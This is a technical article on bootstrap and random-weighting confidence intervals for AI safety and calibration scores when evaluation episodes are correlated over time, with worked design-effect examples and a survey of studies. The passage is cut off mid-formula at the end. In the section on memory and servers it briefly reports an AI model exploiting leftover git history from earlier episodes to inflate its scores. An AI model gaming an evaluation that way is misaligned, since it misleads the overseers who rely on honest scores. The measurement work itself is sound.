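# Random-weighting bootstrap intervals for AI calibration and safety scores when evaluation data are correlated over time

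## What is being checked, and why correlation over time matters

A random-weighting bootstrap estimates the margin of error of a statistic. The evaluator gives every observation a random non-negative weight, recomputes the statistic, repeats this with fresh weights a thousand times or more, and calculates the margin of error from the spread of the results. For an AI system, the statistic may be the share of runs that end in a safety failure, or a measure of how well the system's stated probabilities match what happens. The standard version of the method treats the observations as independent. This assumption often fails for records of AI systems because runs close together in time tend to go well or badly together, and the margin of error is then too small. For a plain average, one can calculate by hand how much too small it is, without using random weights.

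### What the evaluator reports

An episode is one scored run, task attempt or interaction. Before episode t, the system states a probability p_t that some event will happen, such as completing the task. Afterward, the evaluator records the outcome y_t, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, followed this procedure with three language models that carry out command-line tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone. The researchers compared the average estimate with the share of the model's own attempts at that task that passed an automatic check. Some agents instead restate the probability at every step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target in that case as the chance that the whole episode ends in success, given everything that has happened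 so far.

The scores of successive episodes, kept in time order, form a score series. An average safety score is the mean of such a series, such as the share of episodes with a failure. A calibration measure compares the outcomes y_t with the stated probabilities p_t. A system is calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration is checked using the calibration residual, y_t − p_t. If the residuals average −0.2, the system has overstated the event's probability by 20 percentage points on average. However, Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, point out that a system which states the base rate every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing one case from another.

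Both kinds of summary come from a finite number of episodes, and another batch would have produced a different number. Evaluators have largely ignored this and reported scores without error bars. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for computing them, with the aim of changing this habit. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and concluded that reported improvements of two to three percentage points may be only noise.

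The usual remedy is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a procedure designed so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of the ranges contain the true value. Coverage is the share that actually do. It depends on how well the procedure suits the data and can be much lower than 95%.

The "true value" is usually the failure rate that the same system would show in the long run under the same conditions. The share of failures among the recorded episodes needs no interval, because the evaluator knows it exactly. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for benchmarks between accuracy on the fixed questions and accuracy over the wider population of similar questions, which need different intervals.

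For an average over n scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard recipe:

interval = mean ± 1.96 × standard error, where standard error = √(variance of one score / n)

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. A bootstrap produces much the same interval by repeated resampling. The classic version draws n scores at random, with replacement, from the n observed scores, recomputes the statistic, and repeats. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many questions but useful when the estimator is complicated, as calibration measures often are. Both methods in their standard form require the scores to be independent, meaning that knowing one score doesn't change the probabilities for any other.

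### The variance of a mean when scores are correlated

In *Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions*, Crow and Miles (1977) studied communication lines on which errors come in bursts, and they expected error bars computed under independence to be too short. Outcomes of AI episodes can also cluster, because runs launched together can share infrastructure or use near-deterministic decoding (settings under which a model produces almost the same text each time). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) treats such correlation as the most plausible way for independence to fail in agent evaluations.

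The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between scores k episodes apart. For it to be a single number, the series must be stationary, which Politis (2003), in *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis*, defines as the joint distribution of any stretch of the series not depending on where the stretch begins. A stationary series can contain many bursts, as long as a burst is equally likely at any time. A log that drifts or spans a change of model version is not stationary, so even "the failure rate" is ambiguous.

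Now take n scores from a stationary series. Write γ(k) for the autocovariance at lag k, the covariance between scores k episodes apart, so that γ(0) is the ordinary variance of one score. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances over all pairs, each score's pair with itself included. Picture these as an n-by-n table. The diagonal holds n copies of γ(0). One step off the diagonal, on either side, there are n − 1 copies of γ(1), and in general lag k contributes 2(n − k) entries. Dividing the total by n² turns the variance of the sum into the variance of the mean:

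Var(mean) = (1/n) × [γ(0) + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) γ(k)], with k running from 1 to n − 1

Under independence every γ(k) with k above zero vanishes, and Miller's formula comes back. Positive autocorrelation makes the bracket larger. If the series is long and the correlation dies out quickly, the factors 1 − k/n are close to 1 at every lag that matters, and the bracket settles at a limit, the long-run variance:

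long-run variance = γ(0) + 2 × [γ(1) + γ(2) + γ(3) + …]

The design effect is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance of the mean. It equals the long-run variance divided by γ(0), or 1 plus twice the sum of the autocorrelations. The effective sample size is the number of independent episodes that would give an equally precise estimate of the mean, and it equals n divided by the design effect.

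In the simplest kind of dependence the autocorrelation decays geometrically: r at lag one, r² at lag two, and so on. These terms add up to r/(1 − r), so the design effect is 1 + 2r/(1 − r), or

design effect = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

A naive interval, one that ignores the correlation, is too short by the square root of this factor. It extends 1.96 naive standard errors either side of the mean, which is only 1.96/√(design effect) true ones. For 2,000 episodes the consequences are these:

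| Lag-one autocorrelation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1,333 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 667 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 222 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 105 | 35% |

A longer log does not improve the values in the last column, because the naive and correct intervals shrink at the same rate as n grows and their ratio stays the same. When r is negative, failures and successes tend to alternate, the design effect drops below 1, and the naive interval is too wide. The lag-one autocorrelation is not a safe guide by itself, because the design effect adds up the autocorrelations at all lags. For example, an autocorrelation of 0.05 at each of the first 40 lags produces a design effect of 5.

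### The running log

The example used throughout is a log of 2,000 episodes with an overall failure rate of 5%, where y_t = 1 for a failure. The outcomes follow a two-state Markov chain, meaning that the probability of failure in the next episode depends only on whether the current one failed. That probability is 52.5% after a failure and 2.5% otherwise, which gives the overall rate of 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 0.05. On average, such a log contains 100 failures, grouped into about 48 bursts.

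One episode after a failure, the chance of another failure is 52.5%, which is 47.5 points above the usual 5%. Two episodes after, the chance is 0.525 × 0.525 + 0.475 × 0.025, or 28.75%, an excess of 23.75 points. The excess halves with each further episode, so the autocorrelation runs 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Mizera, Pang and Yuan (2015) give the general rule in *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach*, a study of biological networks. If the chain leaves one state with probability α and the other with probability β, the autocorrelation at lag k is (1 − α − β) to the power k. Here, 1 − α − β is 1 − 0.025 − 0.475 = 0.5.

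Suppose the observed failure share comes out at exactly 5%. The two intervals then follow in a few lines.

1. The variance of one score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
2. The design effect is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3, so the long-run variance is 0.1425 and the effective sample size is 2,000/3, or about 667.
3. The naive standard error is √(0.0475/2,000) = 0.49 percentage points. Multiplied by 1.96 this gives 0.96, and an interval from 4.0% to 6.0%.
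4. The correct standard error is √(0.1425/2,000) = 0.84 points. Multiplied by 1.96 this gives 1.65, and an interval from 3.3% to 6.7%.
5. The naive half-width of 0.96 points is 1.13 correct standard errors. A normal variable falls within 1.13 standard deviations of its mean about 74% of the time, and that is the naive interval's coverage.

So an interval that should miss the true rate in one study out of twenty misses it in about one out of four. The limiting formula gives a design effect of 3, which is almost the same as the 2.998 obtained with the factors 1 − k/n left in. The design effect is larger than the average number of failures in a burst, 2.1, because bursts vary in length and an occasional long one moves the failure share more than several short ones do.

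"Correct" assumes that the evaluator knows the autocorrelation, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it from the same log. Muia and Longla (2024) simulated this case in *A Point on Discrete versus Continuous State-Space Markov Chains*. They generated 400 chains per setting from the same two-state model, estimated the rate and the dependence from each chain, and counted how often the resulting 95% interval contained the true rate. In the hardest setting, the rarer outcome made up 10% of the series and was followed by itself 90% of the time, which implies a design effect of 17. Coverage in that setting was 83.5% with 500 observations, 88% with 1,000 and 93% with 5,000.

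Those three cases have effective sample sizes of about 29, 59 and 294. This fits the warning in the title of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), if we count effective observations instead of rows in the log. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96. On a mathematics benchmark with 15 questions, that paper shows normal-theory intervals collapsing to zero width and extending beyond the 0-to-100% scale. The running log has enough data by this standard, with 667 effective episodes, but a log of the same length with r = 0.9 would not.

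### Two uncertainties that are easy to confuse

The system's stated uncertainty, given by the p_t, may be right or wrong. The confidence interval expresses the evaluator's separate uncertainty about how right or wrong the p_t are.

On one of their two benchmarks, Suvarna and colleagues found that predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and by 22 and 38 points for two small ones. These gaps are errors in the models' stated uncertainty. The researchers also resampled the tasks 1,000 times to compute 95% intervals, which describe the uncertainty in their estimates of the gaps. Running more tasks would narrow the intervals but would not reduce the models' overconfidence.

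The same data can be enough to establish one property of a system but not another. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents judge attempts at 100 coding tasks. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished work and gave it a 77% chance of success on average, against a true rate of 22%. A hundred tasks are plenty to establish a gap that large, but they were too few to settle whether agents separate successes from failures better before the work or after it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.62 before the work (interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (interval 0.46 to 0.70).

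Correlation over time belongs to the evaluator's side of this division, but the system's forecasts can change how correlated the calibration residuals are. Suppose two calibrated systems forecast the episodes in the running log. The first states a 5% chance of failure before every episode. The second states 2.5% after a clean episode and 52.5% after a failure. The first system's residuals have the same autocorrelation as the outcomes, so their average has a design effect of 3 and a 95% half-width of 1.65 points. The second system's forecasts already account for everything predictable about the next outcome, so its residuals are uncorrelated. Each has a variance of 0.0356, and the 95% half-width of their average is 0.83 points. Because the outcomes are the same for both systems, an evaluator has to compute the design effect of a calibration measure from the residuals, not from the outcomes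 alone.

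## How strongly AI evaluation data are correlated

Measured lag-one autocorrelations in AI evaluation data range from about zero to 0.93, depending largely on what one row of the log represents. Turns within a conversation can depend heavily on one another, while separately launched tasks in shuffled order may look independent. Some strong correlations do not appear between neighboring rows, so an evaluator needs to know how the data were produced as well as compute autocorrelations.

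### Turns in one conversation

A chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far, and the user's next message depends on that reply. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured the resulting correlation between turns in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbot platforms. The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs, each a user message and its reply. Schessl computed 66 metrics for every turn pair and averaged each metric's lag-one autocorrelation over the conversations.

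Among the families of metrics, average autocorrelation was lowest, at 0.057, for how far the text's numerical representation moves from one turn to the next. It was highest, at 0.928, for running totals, which are highly autocorrelated because each value includes the previous one. If the correlation decays geometrically, the design effects are 1.1 and 27, so for estimating an average, the 11,639 turn pairs are equivalent to about 10,400 independent pairs in the first case and 435 in the second.

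Schessl then tested which metrics were associated with three labels that a language model had assigned to each turn, one of them for manipulative replies. Schessl found 81 statistically significant pairs of metric and label when assuming independent turns, then retested them with a reduced sample size and with a bootstrap that draws whole conversations instead of turns. Only 47 pairs passed both tests, a loss of 42%. Of 30 papers with turn-level tests that Schessl surveyed, 26 did not correct for correlation over time.

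Fifty of the conversations served as a hold-out set. The other 152 produced 44 findings that survived correction and 30 that did not. In the hold-out set, 25 of the 44 surviving findings replicated (57%), compared with 9 of the 30 rejected ones (30%). The correction evidently separated stronger findings from weaker ones. But larger effects are more likely both to survive correction and to replicate, so the gap does not show how much autocorrelation itself mattered. Nearly a third of the rejected findings also replicated, so a finding that fails correction is not necessarily false.

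Schessl also gives a loss rate of 14% for metrics with little memory of earlier turns and 33% for metrics with more. Both are below the overall 42%, which would be impossible if the two groups made up the whole. They cover only 31 of the 81 findings:

| Findings | Tested | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three families with little memory | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Seven families with more memory | 24 | 8 | 33% |
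| Compression metrics, in neither group | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Derived features, in neither group | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| All findings for the manipulation label | 44 | 17 | 39% |
| The other two labels | 37 | 17 | 46% |
| Total | 81 | 34 | 42% |

The two omitted families have low autocorrelations, 0.11 and 0.20. With them included, 9 of 20 findings (45%) on low-autocorrelation metrics did not survive, compared with 33% on metrics with autocorrelations of 0.35 and above. This undercuts Schessl's conclusion that autocorrelation determines which findings survive.

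One likely reason is that lag-one autocorrelation within a conversation does not capture differences between conversations, whereas resampling whole conversations does. A metric can fluctuate from turn to turn and still have a high average in the few conversations that contain most of the manipulation.

The other reason is that the precision of a correlation depends on both series. Its design effect is 1 plus twice the sum, over all lags, of the metric's autocorrelation times the label's. If the lag-1 autocorrelations are 0.928 for the metric and 0.5 for the label, and both decay geometrically, the design effect is 2.7, compared with 27 if only the metric's autocorrelation is used. Schessl's sample-size formula uses only the metric's, which suits an average score but usually discounts the sample size too much for a correlation. If coin flips replaced the labels, the ordinary test would be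 valid because coin flips have no autocorrelation, but the formula leads Schessl to predict a false-positive rate of about 70%.

### Separate agent missions

The bias does not always inflate significance in agent evaluations, although Schessl says it does in conversation data ("never deflation"). In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 30,820 short retail and finance tasks ("missions") through groups of two to four agents. Fixed code scored each agent's work. For 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition, they put the failures in order of execution and estimated the design effect from the first ten autocorrelations.

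The largest lag-one autocorrelation was 0.055 in absolute value. The largest design effect was 1.15, which would make a naive interval about 7% too short. Many design effects were below 1, in which case a naive analysis understates significance.

These values below 1 are weak evidence of real negative correlation. If missions were independent, an estimate from ten lags would have a standard error of about 2 × √(10/n), which is 0.08 for 6,000 missions and 0.24 for 717, so we would expect estimates somewhat above and below 1. Schessl's own advice to analyze changes between turns instead of levels provides a clearer counterexample. If the levels are independent, two successive changes share one level with opposite signs, so their autocorrelation is −0.5 and a naive interval for the average change is far too wide.

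The design of the mission study helps explain its low correlation estimates. A hash function, which works like a fixed shuffle, assigned tasks to missions, so hard tasks did not come in runs. The campaign took about four hours on one day, too short for a daily cycle to appear. Examining only ten lags also cannot reveal weak correlation that lasts. An autocorrelation of 0.01 at every lag up to 300 missions would be smaller than the estimation error at any single lag, even with 6,000 missions, yet it would produce a design effect of about 7.

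Bhardwaj and colleagues also considered a design effect of 1.5, higher than they had measured. They kept the observed failure pattern fixed, divided the number of missions by 1.5, and recomputed a guaranteed lower limit on the success rate of the whole group of agents. With 717 missions, the limit fell from 41.2% to 38.5%, the largest drop in any condition. With 6,000 missions, it fell by less than 0.4 percentage points. An ordinary interval would become 22% wider. The study's conclusions hold at 1.5, but this is weak evidence about the running log, whose design effect is 3.

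In the same data, outcomes within a mission are very strongly correlated. When two agents on the same model worked on one mission in sequence, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92. Logging each agent's verdict as a separate row would produce a design effect of about 1.9 from this correlation alone, even though the missions look independent.

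### Questions on one text and repeated tasks

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommended the clustered standard error for such cases, a technique from the social sciences that has since become a standard reference point for language-model evaluations. A cluster is a group of scores with a common source, such as one passage. With s(i,c) for score i in cluster c and s̄ for the overall mean, the formula is

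clustered standard error = √[ naive standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s(i,c) − s̄)(s(j,c) − s̄) ]

The formula's first term is the diagonal of the n-by-n table of covariances behind the variance of a mean. The triple sum adds the covariances for pairs within each cluster, and the formula sets those for pairs from different clusters to zero. If the scores in each cluster are identical, a cluster counts as one observation. If they are unrelated, the triple sum is close to zero and the formula gives roughly the naive standard error.

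The size of the correction varies widely between tests. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 (a design effect of 9.3) on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

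A bootstrap can make the same correction by resampling clusters. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four language models propose a research idea for each of 200 small groups of papers. A judge model compared the ideas in pairs, with six comparisons per group and 1,200 in total. Comparisons within a group are not independent, because they concern the same papers and each idea appears in three comparisons. When the researchers resampled the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons, the intervals for the models' strengths became 11% to 27% wider. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples because the gaps between the models were large compared with either set of intervals.

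Running the same task repeatedly creates clusters too. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had agents attempt each question up to 64 times and computed the intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that comes from differences between questions. It is also the correlation between two attempts at the same question. On GAIA, a test of multi-step reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, which requires finding facts in several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

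For n tasks with T attempts each, the variance of the mean score is the between-task variance divided by n, plus the within-task variance divided by nT. Dividing this by the naive variance gives

design effect = 1 + (T − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 64 attempts per task, the two GAIA values give design effects of 20 and 50, but Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend a standard error that treats all nT attempts as independent. Its intervals would be 4.5 to 7 times too narrow for accuracy on the wider population of similar tasks. For accuracy on exactly these tasks, they would be 1.2 to 2.1 times too wide, because differences in difficulty between fixed tasks add no sampling error.

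Shuffling the attempts hides this correlation without removing it. The easiest level of GAIA has 53 questions, so 64 attempts at each make 3,392 rows. After shuffling, two neighboring rows belong to the same question about once in 54 cases, and the lag-one autocorrelation is only 0.014, too small to notice in a plot. But the same small correlation is present at all 3,391 lags, and together these correlations still produce the design effect of 50. A low autocorrelation in a shuffled log therefore can't be used to tell whether the tasks repeat.

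### Memory, servers and time of day

Earlier episodes can also affect later ones through what they leave behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of correlated failures. Leftovers can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a record of code changes, from earlier episodes. An evaluator can prevent both problems by starting each episode in a clean environment.

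This remedy is not available for an agent with persistent memory, because the memory is part of the system under evaluation. A wrong note that the agent saves in episode 10 can cause a burst of failures that lasts until something overwrites the note. If useful notes accumulate instead, the failure rate drifts downward and the series is not stationary.

Sharing servers can correlate the results of otherwise unrelated episodes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six memory and processing power settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limit to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, increasing memory fivefold raised scores by 1.5 points.

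When the available resources change during a run, for instance because other jobs compete for the same machines, neighboring episodes tend to succeed or fail together. A fixed resource limit shifts the average score but creates no correlation by itself. A confidence interval can account for changes in resources if the log contains enough of them, but not for the effect of a fixed limit.

Providers cap how many requests they accept in a given time, and the effect of these rate limits on the data depends on how refused requests are scored. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, so a spell of refused requests would appear in their data as a burst of failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues excluded unusable responses and, in one condition, lost 99 of 2,000 planned missions, almost all to rate limits. Excluding them removes the burst, but neighboring rows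 may then be further apart in time than they seem.

The Anthropic engineers also noticed that success rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but they did not measure the fluctuation. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) measured it for one older model and one task in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They sent the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months, and collected 6,930 answers with an average score of 0.63 out of 1. The scores showed no overall drift. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for 20% of the variance of the ten-answer averages, with a swing of 0.14 between the highest and lowest points. The 20% is probably a little too high, because it includes all the variance at the frequencies that stood out, and some of that variance is noise.

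The cycles make up only about 2% of the variance of single answers, but all answers from the same hour share their effect. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 answers in one sitting. The naive standard error is 0.26/√1,000, or 0.008. The cycles add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.04, which more answers in the same sitting would not reduce. The true standard error, relative to the long-run average, is therefore more than four times the naive one. If the evaluator spreads the 1,000 answers over 100 randomly chosen times, the true standard error drops to about 0.009. This is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice to run evaluations at several times and on several days.

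It is unclear how common such cycles are. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran a GPT-4.1 agent over five days, including a weekend. The agent responded faster on the weekend, but its average scores stayed roughly stable. Five days is less than one weekly cycle, so this is only mild evidence against an effect on scores.

Scores can also differ between complete runs without any server effect. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' single-run scores on SWE-Bench-Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. With 500 tasks, independent chance on each task could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points. A spread clearly larger than the tasks' own success rates predict would suggest a shared cause.

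### When a conversation or task can count as one observation

Clustering by conversation or task works when there are many clusters and all important correlation is within them. A benchmark comes close to this if each task starts in a clean environment, the tasks come from unrelated sources, and the runs are spread over time. The evaluator can then ignore the order of turns within a conversation, because the clustered formula allows for any pattern of correlation within a cluster.

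A cluster bootstrap is the same as the ordinary bootstrap when each cluster has only one row. Bhardwaj and colleagues planned to resample missions as clusters, but each mission had only one row. This did little harm because the design effects were near 1. If each of the 2,000 episodes in the running log is a separate conversation, clustering by conversation gives the naive standard error of 0.49 percentage points. The true standard error is 0.84 points, because bursts of failures continue from one conversation into the next.

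Larger clusters can solve this problem. If the evaluator groups the running log into 100 sessions of 20 consecutive episodes, the clustered formula gives an average design effect of 2.8, compared with the true value of 3. The estimate is low because some bursts cross the boundary between two sessions. With sessions of only five episodes, the average falls to 2.2, so sessions have to be long compared with the bursts. The same idea leads to weights that consecutive episodes share.

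An evaluator can check whether correlation crosses clusters by averaging the scores within each cluster, ordering the averages by starting time, and computing their autocorrelation. This would reveal an outage that affects several conversations in a row or a memory that persists between tasks, but not a cause that recurs at scattered times. If the same 50 tasks run every morning and every evening, clustering by either task or hour misses the effect of the other. A change of model version can likewise affect every task at once.

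Schessl's 202 conversations also come from only five users. If users differ in how they write or what they ask for, conversations with the same user are correlated, and bootstrapping over conversations understates the uncertainty in generalizing the findings to other people. Resampling users instead would account for this correlation, but five users are too few to estimate the variance between them reliably.

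## Independent random weights: the Bayesian bootstrap and why correlation defeats it

The ordinary bootstrap resamples episodes, such as conversations or tasks, with replacement, so it counts some several times and leaves others out. The Bayesian bootstrap keeps every episode and gives each one a random weight. It is the simplest kind of random weighting and works well when episodes are independent. But when failures come in bursts, it gives almost exactly the naive interval, because the weights are drawn without regard to which episodes were close together in time.

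### The procedure on five episodes

To compute a 95% interval for a score from n episodes, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw n independent random numbers from the exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Divide each number by their sum. This gives n positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Recompute the score with these weights. For a failure rate, add up the weights of the failed episodes.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times with fresh random numbers.
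5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval.

Suppose five episodes have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 is a failure, so the ordinary failure share is 40%. Two rounds might look like this:

| Episode | Outcome | Round 1: draw | Round 1: weight | Round 2: draw | Round 2: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
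| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.7 | 0.425 |
| Sum | | 5.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |

The reweighted failure share is 0.10 + 0.42 = 52% in round 1 and 12.5% in round 2. For a failure rate, the evaluator can skip the simulation, because the combined weight of k failed episodes out of n follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution on 0 to 1, with parameters k and n − k. With two failures in five episodes, the mean is 40%, the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 6.8% to 80.6%.

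*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025) applied the method to language models, using 10,000 draws to judge whether originally reported results were consistent with repeated runs.

 

Efron's 1979 bootstrap is also a form of random weighting. Each episode's weight is the number of times it appears in the resample, divided by n. With five episodes, a given episode is absent from 33% of resamples, and this share approaches 37% as the log grows. In the example, about 8% of resamples contain neither failure. The resampled failure share can take only six values, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 80%.

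Exponential weights are never zero, so no observation drops out. Ming, Yu and colleagues list this among the benefits of continuous weights in *Random Weighting Approximation of M-estimators with Increasing Dimensions of Parameter*, and they recommend the exponential distribution for general use. Keeping every observation matters most for statistics that need at least two distinct observations. Clyde and Lee point out in *Bagging and the Bayesian Bootstrap* that a correlation, for example, is undefined if a resample repeats a single episode n times.

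The two methods barely differ for a plain average. Clyde and Lee report that, with n episodes, the variance of Efron's weights is (n + 1)/n times that of the Bayesian bootstrap weights, which is 20% more with five episodes and 0.05% more with 2,000. Both methods put weight only on values that occurred, so neither gives a usable interval for a log without failures.

### A posterior or a sampling distribution

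Rubin introduced the method in *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (1981) to simulate a posterior distribution, which describes beliefs about an unknown quantity after seeing the data. Here the unknowns are the probabilities ω_1, …, ω_n of the observed values. The prior, which describes beliefs before seeing the data, is proportional to the product of all the 1/ω_i. The probability of observing each value once is proportional to the product of all the ω_i. Multiplying the two gives a constant, so the posterior is flat, meaning that all sets of positive weights ω_i that sum to 1 are equally plausible.

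Independent exponential variables divided by their sum follow the flat Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, so each reweighting is one plausible version of the population. The percentiles of the reweighted scores form a credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

Zheng (1987), in *The Expansion of Random Weighing Distribution for Sample Mean*, used random weights for a different purpose, to approximate the sampling distribution. This is the distribution of the error X̄ − μ, the sample mean minus the true mean, over repeated studies. Zheng approximated it by the distribution of

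2 × Σ (X_i − X̄) V_i

where the weights V_i follow a Dirichlet(4, …, 4) distribution. To generate them, the evaluator gives each episode the sum of four exponential draws and then divides by the total. Zheng proved that, once both distributions are standardized, the largest gap between them shrinks faster than 1/√n. The number 4 gives the weights a skewness of 1, so the reweighted means are as lopsided as the real errors. Exponential weights have a skewness of 2 and double the lopsidedness, which matters little in long logs.

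The "non i.i.d. situation" in the subtitle of Zheng's paper means that the observations may have different distributions, for instance because some episodes produce noisier scores than others. The observations must still be independent, so the result does not cover correlated data.

### The scaling factor and the general condition

The 2 in Zheng's formula is a scaling factor. A sum of four exponential draws has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so the weights vary only half as much, relative to their mean, as exponential ones. Without correction, the interval would be half as wide as it should be, the same error as ignoring a design effect of 4. In general,

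scaling factor = mean of the raw weights / standard deviation of the raw weights

and each end of the interval is

estimate + scaling factor × (percentile − estimate)

Exponential weights need no correction, while weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 need a correction factor of √3. The same correction applies to schemes that vary too much. The double bootstrap, which resamples from a resample, has √2 times the usual spread according to *Bootstrap consistency for general semiparametric M-estimation* (2009), so its deviations have to be divided by √2.

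Mason and Newton (1992), in *A Rank Statistics Approach to the Consistency of a General Bootstrap*, showed that many weighting schemes work for the same reason. They required the weights to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when the weights are reordered. Efron's and Rubin's weights both meet this requirement. Mammen, in *Bootstrap, Wild Bootstrap and Generalized Bootstrap*, states two further conditions for weights normalized to average 1. First, their average squared deviation must converge to a fixed positive number, which the scaling factor then brings to 1. Second, extreme weights must contribute nothing to this average in the limit, so that a few episodes cannot dominate. Weights whose variance grows with the sample size violate the first condition and need a separate theory.

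*Exchangeably Weighted Bootstraps of the General Empirical Process* (Praestgaard and Wellner, 1993) extended the result from one average to families of averages at once. One of its conditions, as summarized in *Bootstrap Limit Theory* (Wellner, 2010), is that the largest deviation among the weights grows more slowly than √n. Exponential weights easily meet this condition. The largest of 2,000 such weights is about 8 on average, while √2,000 is about 45.

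These conditions all concern the weights, but the theorems also assume that the observations are independent. Mammen's version shows how they use this assumption. If the error of the average follows a normal distribution with the naive variance, exchangeable weights reproduce that distribution. On the running log, the weights still reproduce the normal distribution with the naive variance, even though it is too narrow.

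### Why the covariances drop out

A short calculation shows this directly. Let x_i be the score of episode i, w_i its weight, and d_i = x_i − x̄ its deviation from the ordinary mean. Because the weights sum to 1, the reweighted mean differs from x̄ by Σ w_i d_i. The scores stay fixed while the weights vary, so the variance across reweightings is

conditional variance = Σ_i Σ_j Cov(w_i, w_j) d_i d_j

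Every weight in the Bayesian bootstrap has variance (n − 1)/[n²(n + 1)]. Every pair of weights has covariance −1/[n²(n + 1)], which is slightly negative because a larger share for one episode leaves less for the others. This gives

conditional variance = [(n − 1) Σ d_i² − Σ_{i≠j} d_i d_j] / [n²(n + 1)]

The deviations add up to zero, so the square of their sum is zero too. That square equals Σ d_i² + Σ_{i≠j} d_i d_j, so the sum over pairs must be −Σ d_i². Writing s² for the average squared deviation, Σ d_i²/n, we get

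conditional variance = n Σ d_i² / [n²(n + 1)] = s²/(n + 1)

In the five-episode example, s² is 0.24 and the conditional variance is 0.24/6 = 0.04, which matches the standard deviation of 20 points.

Correlation over time shows up in the products d_i d_j for nearby episodes. For example, the average product of neighboring deviations estimates the lag-one autocovariance. But the Bayesian bootstrap multiplies the products for all pairs by the same number, and the sum of these products does not depend on the order of the episodes. The conditional variance is therefore the same for the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 as for 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, even though the four neighboring products sum to 0.04 in the first sequence and −0.96 in the second.

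The problem affects the whole bootstrap distribution, including its variance, and arises with any exchangeable weights, including exponential ones. Reordering the episodes has the same effect as reordering the weights, and exchangeable weights have the same joint distribution in any order. An evaluator could therefore sort the running log so that all its failures come first without changing the bootstrap interval for the failure rate.

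Positive correlation slightly reduces s², which makes the interval narrower when it should be wider. The expected value of s² is the variance of one score minus the variance of the mean, and positive correlation increases the variance of the mean. On the running log, this reduces s² by 0.15%.

Palm and Nagler (2023), in *An Online Bootstrap for Time Series*, give a formula that also points to a remedy. For weights with mean 1 and scores with mean zero, the bootstrap variance of the mean is, on average over possible logs,

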